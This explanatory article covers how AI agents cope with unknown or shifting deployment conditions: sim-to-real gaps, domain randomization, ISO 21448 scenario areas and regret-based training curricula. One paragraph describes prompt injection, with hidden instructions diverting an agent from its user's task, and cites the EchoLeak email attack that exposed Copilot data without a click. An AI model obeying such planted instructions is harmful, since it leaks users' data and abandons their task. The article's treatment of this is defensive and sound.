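# Preparing AI Agents for Conditions That Are Unknown or Changing at Deployment

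## What does it mean for an agent's working conditions to be unknown or to shift?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world. Examples include a driverless taxi and a language model that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent takes intermediate steps that have effects of their own. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in the sequence can grow into a serious one.

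Developers train and test an agent under one set of conditions, and the agent then works under others. It may have to navigate unfamiliar streets or use software that a vendor updated overnight. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the mix of situations an agent encounters in training or testing and the mix it encounters in use.

An agent's environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, real or simulated. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into its next action. Many agents acquire their policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Errors on a real road can do serious damage, so most of this training takes place in simulators, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025). The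 policy still reflects the simulator's inaccuracies when the agent is used in the real world. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting difference between the agent's behavior in simulation and in the real environment. Da and colleagues measure it by computing one metric, such as the success rate, in both places and subtracting the real value from the simulated one. A robot arm that completes 95% of its simulated grasps and 70% of its real ones has a gap of 25 percentage points.

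### Four places where practice and use can differ

The standard mathematical description of the loop between agent and environment is the Markov decision process. At each step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ and the agent takes an action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to a new state with probability *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

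*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent seldom has access to the whole state. It receives an observation *o*ₜ, perhaps a camera image or the text of a message, and the version of the model that includes this limit is the partially observable Markov decision process.

Practice can therefore differ from use in four parts: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Roboticists have sorted their sim-to-real problems this way for some time. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed that developers of language-model agents do the same, arguing that these developers are rediscovering old problems under new names. The paper is a research agenda, and most of its evidence comes from other people's experiments.

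An agent's observations can differ between training and deployment. The driving policy in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) learned from a simulated bird's-eye view, a grid of 192 by 192 cells with 14 layers of information and no gaps. A real car has only what its sensors pick up, so the developers had to add a component that rebuilds the simulator's view from sensor data. For software agents, Liu and colleagues point to the user's language, which can affect tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other programs. When users wrote in Chinese, models often chose the right tool but filled in the values in Chinese where the program required English. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% when users wrote in English to 28.5% when they wrote in Chinese, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) treats values in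 the wrong language as a separate kind of error, because a tool call can be correct in meaning and still be unusable. Unfamiliarity with the language cannot be the whole explanation, because all five models in Liu and colleagues' comparison made fewer errors with Igbo, a Nigerian language, than with Chinese.

An agent's actions change at deployment when a command has a different effect than it had in training, or when different options are available. In most simulators, a robot's commands take effect immediately, but real mechanical parts respond after a delay. For a software agent, the actions are the tools available to it. Training sets give every tool a distinct name, but in a real installation two servers may offer different tools with the same name.

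A transition mismatch means that the same action in the same state has a different result in deployment than it had in training. If a simulator sets a floor's friction too high, a push that moved a box ten centimeters in training may move it thirty on the real floor. The equivalent for a software agent is a tool that always responded promptly in training but times out or returns an incomplete reply in deployment.

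The reward in a simulator covers only the outcomes its designers thought of. A delivery robot might be rewarded for speed in a simulated building with no people, so nothing in its training would discourage it from startling someone. Software agents are usually rewarded for calling the correct tool, but the business that runs them also has to pay for each call and wait for the answer. Liu and colleagues count leaving this expense and delay out of the reward as a reward mismatch.

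*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such mismatches reduce software agents' accuracy. It disturbed 199 short tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each traced to a bug report or a published study. Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when observations were disturbed, mostly by 10 to 20 for actions, by about 30 for transitions and by about 40 for rewards. Larger models did not reliably do better. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 51 points under reward disturbances and 40 under transition disturbances, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 43 and 30.

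The ranking depends heavily on which disturbances the researchers chose. Their observation tests used typing errors and rephrasings, which models handle far better than a change of language. Their "reward" tests used misleading tool names and cost labels, which could equally count as observations because the agent reads them. In the transition tests, the first call always failed, so the 30 points measure the damage after an error, not how often errors occur. Each task involved a single request, and all the models except OpenAI's o4-mini had at most 32 billion parameters.

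In longer tasks, a disturbance in one part of the loop can spread to the others. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes such a cascade, in which a misread request produces a wrong call and the agent bases its next decision on the reply. A developer who sees only the final failure may therefore repair the wrong part. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared three learning algorithms in small grid worlds while changing one part at a time. The algorithms' ranking depended on which part changed, and none performed best throughout. A claim that an agent is "robust" therefore needs to specify which part the testers changed.

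### Fixed, drifting and hostile conditions

The timing of a change also matters, as does whether anyone controls it. Some conditions are fixed but unknown. For example, a robot's developers cannot know the coefficient of friction of a warehouse floor before delivery, but it will be much the same a month later. They can train the robot for the whole plausible range of friction, or have it measure the floor on arrival. If *J*(π, *e*) is the return of policy π in environment *e*, a sensible target is a high average of *J* over the environments the robot might encounter.

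Other conditions change while the agent is working, and a good average score across fixed environments is weak evidence that it can handle such changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks, changing the scene either before or during a run. Success rates fell by 25 to 42 percentage points with changes made beforehand and by 17 to 33 with changes made during the run. The two ranges cover partly different disturbances, so it is more informative to compare results for the same disturbance. A policy named LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the target container was moved beforehand, but in only 29.2% when it was moved mid-run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came mid-run, so neither test could have replaced the other.

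When conditions shift over months, an agent needs reserves as well as quick reactions. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated firm for 132 months. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when business conditions turned from favorable to adverse. The human comparison player had built up more than $150 million in cash early on. Only one agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B, saved on a similar scale and survived the downturn, while most of the others stayed near their initial $15 million. Those agents had done well enough until conditions changed, so a test that ended at month 30 would not have revealed the problem.

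Software agents also face drift in their tools, because the interfaces of outside programs change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent's own actions can cause drift by altering its environment.

Conditions chosen by an opponent differ from the others because the opponent can study the agent and pick whatever makes it fail. For software agents, the typical case is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any click by the user. The relevant quantity is therefore the lowest value of *J*(π, *e*) among the environments the opponent can bring about, rather than an average over likely emails.

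One deployment can involve all of this. A driverless taxi in a new city faces an unfamiliar street layout, then its first winter there, and perhaps pedestrians who have learned how to make it stop.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has formal terms for part of this problem. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera and its software may work exactly as designed and still misread a scene. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in the specification or in the system's performance.

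The standard sorts driving scenarios by two questions: do the developers know of the scenario, and does it lead to hazardous behavior? The summaries in Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, and in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) give these aims for the four areas:

| Area | Scenarios | Aim |
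|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Maintain or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk and modify the system until it is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level through a testing strategy |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Maintain or enlarge |

Developers make progress by moving scenarios between areas. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and successfully repairing the hazard moves it to area 1. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common and deadly scenario can carry more risk than a thousand very rare ones.

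"Unknown" means more here than in the warehouse example, where the robot's developers knew that floor friction varies and lacked only the value. Nobody has listed the scenarios in area 3, so nobody can set a range for them in a simulator. The standard therefore calls for statistical evidence that the remaining risk is small enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 evaluation methods without fixing a number. The evidence has to come from tests that represent real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of them at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only data from customers' own cars can provide it, and their project plans to use this kind of data.

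The standard covers drift, since it requires a plan for monitoring vehicles in the field and has manufacturers reconsider the risk if traffic rules or surroundings change. It does not cover opponents, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. As an example of such abuse, ISO's 2021 draft describes a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor. The draft refers attacks on a vehicle's security to other standards.

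A manufacturer can also shrink the problem by limiting where the vehicle drives. An agent's operating scope is the set of conditions in which it is allowed to work. For vehicles, this is called the operational design domain, and it might cover certain streets in dry weather. Similarly, a software agent might be allowed to issue refunds up to a fixed sum but have to pass larger ones to a person. These limits help only if the agent can tell when it is about to cross them, and conditions sometimes change without warning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a safety case should also cover situations where an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of its domain.

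### The same agent under a different mix of cases

Performance can fall sharply even when no new scenario appears. Suppose an agent that handles insurance claims fails in 1% of ordinary cases and in 60% of rare ones. If a share *w* of its traffic is rare, its overall failure rate is

(1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 60%.

When rare cases make up 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.99% + 0.60% = 1.59%. The company then opens the service in a second country, where this kind of claim is common, and their share of traffic rises to 10%. The failure rate becomes 0.90% + 6.00% = 6.90%, more than four times as high, though the agent has not changed. The proportion of failures caused by these cases rises from 38% to 87%.

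*Change is Hard* (2023) calls such a change in proportions subpopulation shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world datasets for studying distribution shift, describes it as training and test data that mix the same groups with different weights. If the company recorded the two kinds of claim separately, it could have calculated the 6.9% failure rate before the launch, provided that the failure rate within each kind stays the same abroad. If it recorded only the overall rate, 1.59% was its best forecast. Even with separate records, a test of 1,000 claims at the original mix would include only about ten rare ones from which to estimate the 60% failure rate. Someone who wanted the agent to fail could send it only rare claims, and it would fail on 60% of them.

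Developers can prepare an agent for unknown or changing conditions in several ways. Varied training exposes the agent to many versions of its environment, for instance through domain randomization, which randomly changes a simulator's settings between practice runs. A rehearsal is any run before full release that resembles the later work, such as a simulation, a replay of recorded traffic or a supervised trial. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the system fail. Staged release expands the agent's users, places or permissions step by step, with a check at each step, so that developers can find cases nobody anticipated while few people depend on the agent.

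## Can an agent be trained so that reality looks like one more variation?

Domain randomization is meant for conditions that are fixed but unknown, such as the friction of a warehouse floor. Its premise is that if a policy is trained on simulated floors that vary enough, the real floor will be no more unusual for it than another simulated one.

Developers begin by choosing which simulator settings to vary, such as friction, the weight of a load or the delay before a motor responds, and they set a range for each. At the start of each practice run, or episode, the program draws a new value for every setting. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over many episodes. Training therefore looks for the policy π that maximizes

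E[*J*(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ,

where μ is one complete set of values, ρ is the distribution the values come from, and *J*(π, μ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those values. Random draws are needed because there are too many combinations to try them all. With 95 settings, the number in one of the experiments below, testing only a high and a low value of each would take 2⁹⁵ simulations, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

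Because training maximizes average performance across the simulated environments, a policy can score well and still fail in a small part of the range. This is one reason some developers choose training environments by regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, instead of at random. The formula also doesn't include the real environment, so success there depends on the real values lying inside the ranges. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system before randomizing it, so that the ranges include the real values.

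### From random pictures to random physics

In an early test of vision alone, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. They did not try to make the simulation realistic. Surfaces had random colors, gradients and checker patterns, the lights and camera moved, and up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table. The network's error averaged about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

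*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why this can work. An image depends on relevant properties, such as the object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the correct answer is the same for every texture, a network whose output changes with texture makes avoidable errors, so training teaches it to ignore texture.

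Physics is harder to handle this way because the right action depends on properties such as friction. A push that works on a slippery table would be wrong on a rough one. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 settings. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. Some policies had memory, an internal record that the network updates at every step, and others did not. On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials and the one without memory in 67% of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials.

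Memory helps because it lets a policy work out its current conditions. Suppose a robot has to slide a box onto a mark without overshooting, on a floor that may be slippery or rough. A policy without memory has to push gently enough for the slippery floor, so it is slow on the rough one. A policy with memory can push gently once, compare the push with how far the box moved, and then push as hard as the floor allows. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips under the puck their robot was pushing, which changed how the puck slid, their policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials.

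### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

Choosing the ranges by hand took OpenAI's robotics team months of trial and error on an earlier project. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated that work. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot, and widens it as follows:

1. Pick one setting at random and fix it at the lower or upper edge of its current range. Draw all the other settings from their ranges.
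2. Run the policy in this environment and record how well it does.
3. Once enough results have accumulated for that edge, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the edge outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the edge inward.
4. In between, train the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can handle. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s², a far wider range than is found on Earth, and the cube's width varied between 4.9 and 6.6 cm. The researchers measured the total variation by averaging log(upper limit − lower limit) over all the settings. The cube policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

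Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn to handle the cube. In each real trial, the hand began with a solved cube and had to carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full scramble took 43 moves (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube). Each row of the table covers ten trials.

| Training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
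|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest variation | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full scramble in two trials out of ten, and only with a cube that measured its own face angles. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row would correspond to about 96% per move, so the hand failed most trials despite being fairly reliable at each step.

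The policies in the rows with months of training also used more computing power, so those rows do not isolate the effect of wider ranges. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of requested orientations, allowed a fairer comparison. The team trained two policies for the same time with the same settings, one on hand-set ranges and the other on automatic ones. They scored similarly in simulation, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes out of a possible 50, but on the real hand the policy trained on hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 and the other averaged 13.3. The team also reinstalled a policy from its earlier project. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the original hardware but now averaged 4.0, presumably because the researchers had since modified the robot and the simulation.

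For the perturbation tests, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of these conditions appeared in training, but the policy still managed several rotations and flips under each. The researchers did not count successes and failures, so the tests do not show how often the policy would succeed.

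The researchers measured the policy's adaptation more carefully in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-trial, its flips slowed and then sped up again. When they disabled a finger joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, though never to the level of an undamaged hand. They also used a separate network to predict the cube's physical properties from the policy's memory. It predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for mass was only 50 to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The policy had apparently recorded the properties that affected its task, although nobody had trained it to do so.

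### How a legged robot infers the ground it is walking on

In the cube project, this kind of inference emerged as a by-product of training. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) built it in deliberately for a 12 kg four-legged robot. The method, rapid motor adaptation, has two training stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 numbers describing the current conditions, including friction, the load, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. No real robot would have this information. An encoder network compresses the 17 numbers into eight, called *z*, and the policy chooses its next movement from *z*, the robot's present state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so *z* comes to represent the aspects of the conditions that should affect how the robot moves.

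The second stage trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate *z* without the privileged information. The module receives only the robot's states and actions over the last half-second. Its training minimizes the squared difference between its estimate *ẑ* and the true *z*, which the simulator can still calculate. The module can estimate *z* because the same command moves the joints differently under different conditions. On oil, for instance, a leg slides farther than it would on concrete. During this stage, the robot walks using the module's estimates, including the bad early ones, so the module also learns from the stumbles that its errors cause. On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second.

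Kumar and colleagues compared the methods in simulations whose conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second. Rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5% of episodes and plain domain randomization in 62.4%. A policy that received the true *z* reached 76.2%, so estimating *z* gave about four-fifths of the improvement over domain randomization that knowing it gave. A variant that estimated the physical values themselves reached only 56.5%. Different combinations of mass and friction can produce the same motion, and the robot doesn't need to tell them apart to know how to move.

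The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, although its training had included no sinking ground or vegetation. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down stairs on a hiking trail and in 90% of runs across an oily sheet. It could also carry 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. The samples were small, with five trials per method in the indoor tests. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell when a drop was too sudden for half a second of experience to help.

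### Results from 2025 and 2026

Randomization has since become routine in humanoid robot projects, and training with it has become much faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained two humanoid models to walk in that time, while varying mass, friction and delay and pushing the simulated robots every few seconds. In *AdaptManip* (2026), a humanoid lifts and carries boxes using policies that each took about a day to train on a single graphics card. Training varied the box's size, weight and balance, and a network with memory estimates where the box is. The system then ran on a real robot without further tuning.

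Tasks that combine walking with handling objects remain difficult for robots. *Zero-HLM* (2026) further trained an existing robot model on either simulated or real demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations of either type, real-world success rates were similar, and the rate for the simulated ones was 43.3%. When the robot's starting point, the table or the objects were moved to places that the real demonstrations had not covered, a model trained on a broad simulated set succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for the model trained on 100 real demonstrations. The simulated set was eight times as large, so some of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. However, simulated demonstrations are easy to produce in large numbers, which is much of the practical case for using them.

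### Overcautious policies and missing features

Plain randomization over wide ranges favors movements that are acceptable in all conditions over movements that are best in the current ones. Kumar and colleagues blamed this for the weaker score of plain randomization in their comparison, calling its policy "very conservative". Their own robot behaved similarly with its adaptation module switched off. With loads above 8 kg, it rarely fell but did not move forward. Inferring the conditions more accurately reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *ZEST* (2026), which trained robots in athletic movements, kept its variations of mass small because too much variability made policies either overly conservative or overly aggressive.

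A worse problem arises when the settings leave out a feature that matters. Peng and colleagues retrained their puck-pushing policy several times, holding one type of setting fixed each time. Real-world success fell from 89% to 64% without variation in the arm's mass, 48% without variation in the puck's friction, 29% without random timing between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Timing and noise mattered more than friction, which is the more obvious feature to vary in a pushing task. Tobin and colleagues found the same in vision. When they left irrelevant objects out of training, the error on a bare table hardly changed, but on a cluttered one it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

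Which feature matters most also differs between tasks. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid that walks using a camera succeeded in 41% of simulated tests without visual randomization. Varying the camera's position raised this to 48%, and varying the lighting raised it to 87%. In *AffordSim* (2026), object position mattered most for a real arm placing a banana on a plate. The best model succeeded in 50% of trials with full randomization, 40% without lighting changes and 10% without position changes. Widening the range of positions from 10 to 20 cm raised its success from 30% to 50%, but widening it to 30 cm lowered it to 40%. Each *AffordSim* figure comes from ten trials, so that last decline reflects only one more failure.

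Developers often discover what a simulation left out only when they use the real machine. The policy in *HuMBLE* (2026) was trained with random variations, but when its developers first ran it on a real humanoid, the ankles were far too stiff, so they added uneven ground to the simulation. Automatic domain randomization would not have found this omission, because it only widens the ranges of settings that someone has already listed. Some newer methods use real-world data to guide the simulation, as *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes, but this requires access to the real environment before release. Mathematical bounds on the harm from simulator error don't solve the problem either, because they require an estimate of how large that error is.

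### The indoor training effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found cases where an agent that will face messy conditions should not practice in them, contrary to what all these methods assume. They rebuilt the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on grids small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible move from every position. They then added random noise to those probabilities at two strengths, so that a ghost in Pac-Man, for example, might occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. With different layouts and opponents, this made 60 versions of the games.

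For each comparison, the researchers trained one group of agents in the noisy game and another in the clean game, then tested both in the noisy game. The agents used two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, which keep a table of estimated values for every action in every position. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

In several versions of all three games, the agents trained in the clean game scored higher than those trained with noise. This happened at both noise levels and with both algorithms, and also when the researchers changed the opponents' behavior instead of adding noise, for example by making ghosts teleport. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents per group, even a small difference would be significant. Bono and colleagues present the scores as learning curves, so the typical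 size of the advantage is hard to state. In other versions, the agents trained with noise did better.

The researchers looked for an explanation in what the agents had explored. They calculated the share of position-action pairs that only one of the two groups had tried. On average, this share was larger in the versions where training with noise worked better. When both groups had explored much the same situations, the clean game may simply have made the rules easier to learn. When noise led to situations that never arose in the clean game, the agents trained on the clean game were unprepared. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares this to a tennis player who has practiced only forehands indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors. The evidence is only correlational, and the paper's correlations between the difference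 in exploration and the clean group's advantage are positive (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong), although the explanation predicts negative ones. The paper may contain a sign error.

The effect must come from imperfect learning. No policy from the clean game can score higher in the noisy game than the best possible policy for the noisy game, so agents that train with noise can lose only if they fail to find that best policy. This limits how far the result applies to robots. The added noise was also centered on the clean game, which made clean training a good guide to average test conditions. A robot's developers have no such assurance about their simulator, and Peng and colleagues' policy without randomization never succeeded on the real arm. The game agents also had no memory, so they could not infer the current conditions from recent moves. Bono and colleagues report similar results for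 a neural-network learner on Pac-Man, but they did not test robots and list real-world environments as future work.

The study does support starting with easy conditions. Akkaya and colleagues also found, in simulation with their block-turning task, that policies trained on wide ranges of conditions from the start learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew with its ability. The wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. *HuMBLE* likewise began training on flat ground, so that the policy could pick up the style of recorded human movement before it faced rough terrain.

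## Who should choose the conditions an agent practices on?

If practice should start easy and become harder, something has to choose which conditions come next. Plain domain randomization chooses them at random. The automatic version used for OpenAI's robot hand also chooses mostly at random, but from ranges that grow. Other methods choose environments based on how the current policy performs. An adversary searches for environments where the policy's return is lowest, while a regret-based generator searches for those where the policy's regret is highest.

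### Average, worst case and regret in four environments

The regret of policy π in environment *e* is

Regret(π, *e*) = max *J*(π′, *e*) − *J*(π, *e*),

where the maximum covers all available policies π′. Suppose there are only two, X and Y, and four environments:

| | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of X | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Average 5.5, lowest 0 |
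| Return of Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Average 5.25, lowest 0 |
| Regret of X | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Highest 5 |
| Regret of Y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Highest 3 |

Environment 4 is impossible, like a maze whose exit is walled off, so both policies score 0 there and tie on worst-case score. X has the higher average score. Y has the lower maximum regret, because it never scores more than 3 points below the best achievable score.

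The rules also lead to different practice. An adversary would keep presenting environment 4, where there is nothing to learn. A regret-based generator would skip it, because regret there is zero, and would give X more practice in environment 3.

Choosing Y can lower average performance, however. If environments 1 and 2 each make up 45% of real cases and the others 5% each, X averages 9.1 and Y only 6.65. Maximum regret doesn't depend on these frequencies, so minimizing it makes sense only if the developers don't know them or can't accept a bad result in a rare case. The ranking also depends on which other policies are available. If a third policy scored 14 in environment 1 and 0 elsewhere, Y's highest regret would rise to 7 while X's stayed at 5, so the rule would select X instead.

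Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace the three rules to decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the maximum regret in 1951. They argue for Savage's rule using tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 in all five environments, while five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. The policies that sometimes fail have a higher average score, 80 compared with 75, but the policy that always succeeds has a lower maximum regret, 25 compared with 100. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing maximum regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that scores vary less within successes and within failures than the gap between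 the two groups.

### How PAIRED estimates regret with two agents

In unsupervised environment design, developers supply an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm sets those features to suit the current policy. Exact regret requires the best possible policy for every setting, which developers almost never have. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent as a stand-in:

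1. A generator network builds an environment, for example by placing the start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a grid.
2. The agent that the developers want to train, called the protagonist, attempts it several times. So does a second agent, the antagonist.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

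The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. Estimated regret is highest for mazes that only the antagonist solves, especially the easiest ones. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, an agent that reached the goal after *M* steps, out of a limit of *T*, received a reward of 1 − 0.9 × *M*/*T*. With a limit of 250 steps, a maze that the antagonist solves in 50 steps and the protagonist never solves gives an estimated regret of 0.82. If the antagonist takes 150 steps instead, the estimate falls to 0.46. The generator therefore tends to produce mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability, and has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

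The researchers tested the agents on mazes designed by hand, with 50 trials per method on each. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, those trained against an adversary in 10%, and those trained on random layouts in none. On the hardest, called Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Agents trained by every method did reasonably well on simple layouts, but PAIRED's did better than the others in mazes with long corridors, which random placement of blocks almost never produces.

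The theoretical result behind PAIRED is stronger than these scores, but it assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no participant can do better by changing only its own behavior. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist together are the best possible response to the protagonist. Under these assumptions, no other policy has a lower maximum regret than the protagonist's across all the environments that the open features allow.

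Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may never settle into an equilibrium, and developers have no routine way to check whether it has. Without the assumption that the generator and antagonist act together, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which means little if the antagonist performs poorly. The lowest achievable maximum regret may also be large if no single policy does well in every environment. The result also does not cover features of the environment that the developers did not leave open to variation.

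### Replaying and editing levels

A generator network is hard to train because it receives a single score after a long series of placements. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead creates levels (fixed configurations of an environment) at random and then selects which ones the agent should repeat.

The program chooses which levels to repeat using a prediction that many learning algorithms already make, the return the agent can expect from its current position. A level's score is the average size of the errors in this prediction during the agent's latest attempt. The errors are small on levels the agent always fails, because the algorithm learns to predict failure, and on levels it has mastered. Large errors should therefore indicate levels at the limit of its ability. The program ranks the levels by score and, in the simplest setting, makes the chance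 of repeating each one proportional to 1/rank. With three levels, the chances are 55%, 27% and 18%. Old scores become unreliable as the agent changes, so the program reserves some repeats for levels the agent has not attempted for a long time.

This method significantly improved scores on unseen levels in ten of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection of video games with generated levels. When Jiang and colleagues combined it with the previous leading method, which alters the images the agent receives, test returns were more than 76% higher than with standard training.

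A later variant trains the agent only on repeated levels and only scores new ones. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, explain that this variant has an equilibrium guarantee like PAIRED's, but that random creation seldom produces complex levels of the right difficulty. Their method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to levels the agent has just practiced, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps an edited level if its estimated regret is high. This works only if regret changes gradually, so that a small edit to a useful level usually gives another useful one.

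ACCEL began with empty rooms and built up mazes with more walls and longer routes than the other methods produced. On held-out mazes, its average success rate, excluding the best and worst quarters of results, was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for level replay.

DeepMind used an adaptive curriculum on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the terrain and the rules of the games. Its 2021 agents could play some hand-designed games that were not in their training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The 2023 agents had memory and improved over a few attempts at an unfamiliar task, without further changes to their networks. The held-out tasks still used XLand's own physics and objects, so they tested new combinations of familiar parts more than new kinds of environment.

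### Do the regret scores measure regret?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked which levels the usual scores select. They used level replay to train a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles with a laser range finder. They then collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared two common regret estimates with its success rate on each level.

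One estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. It rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn. The other, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results beat the prediction. It was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but so noisy that levels the agent had already solved often ranked high. As a result, a large part of training went to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the return predictions are poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

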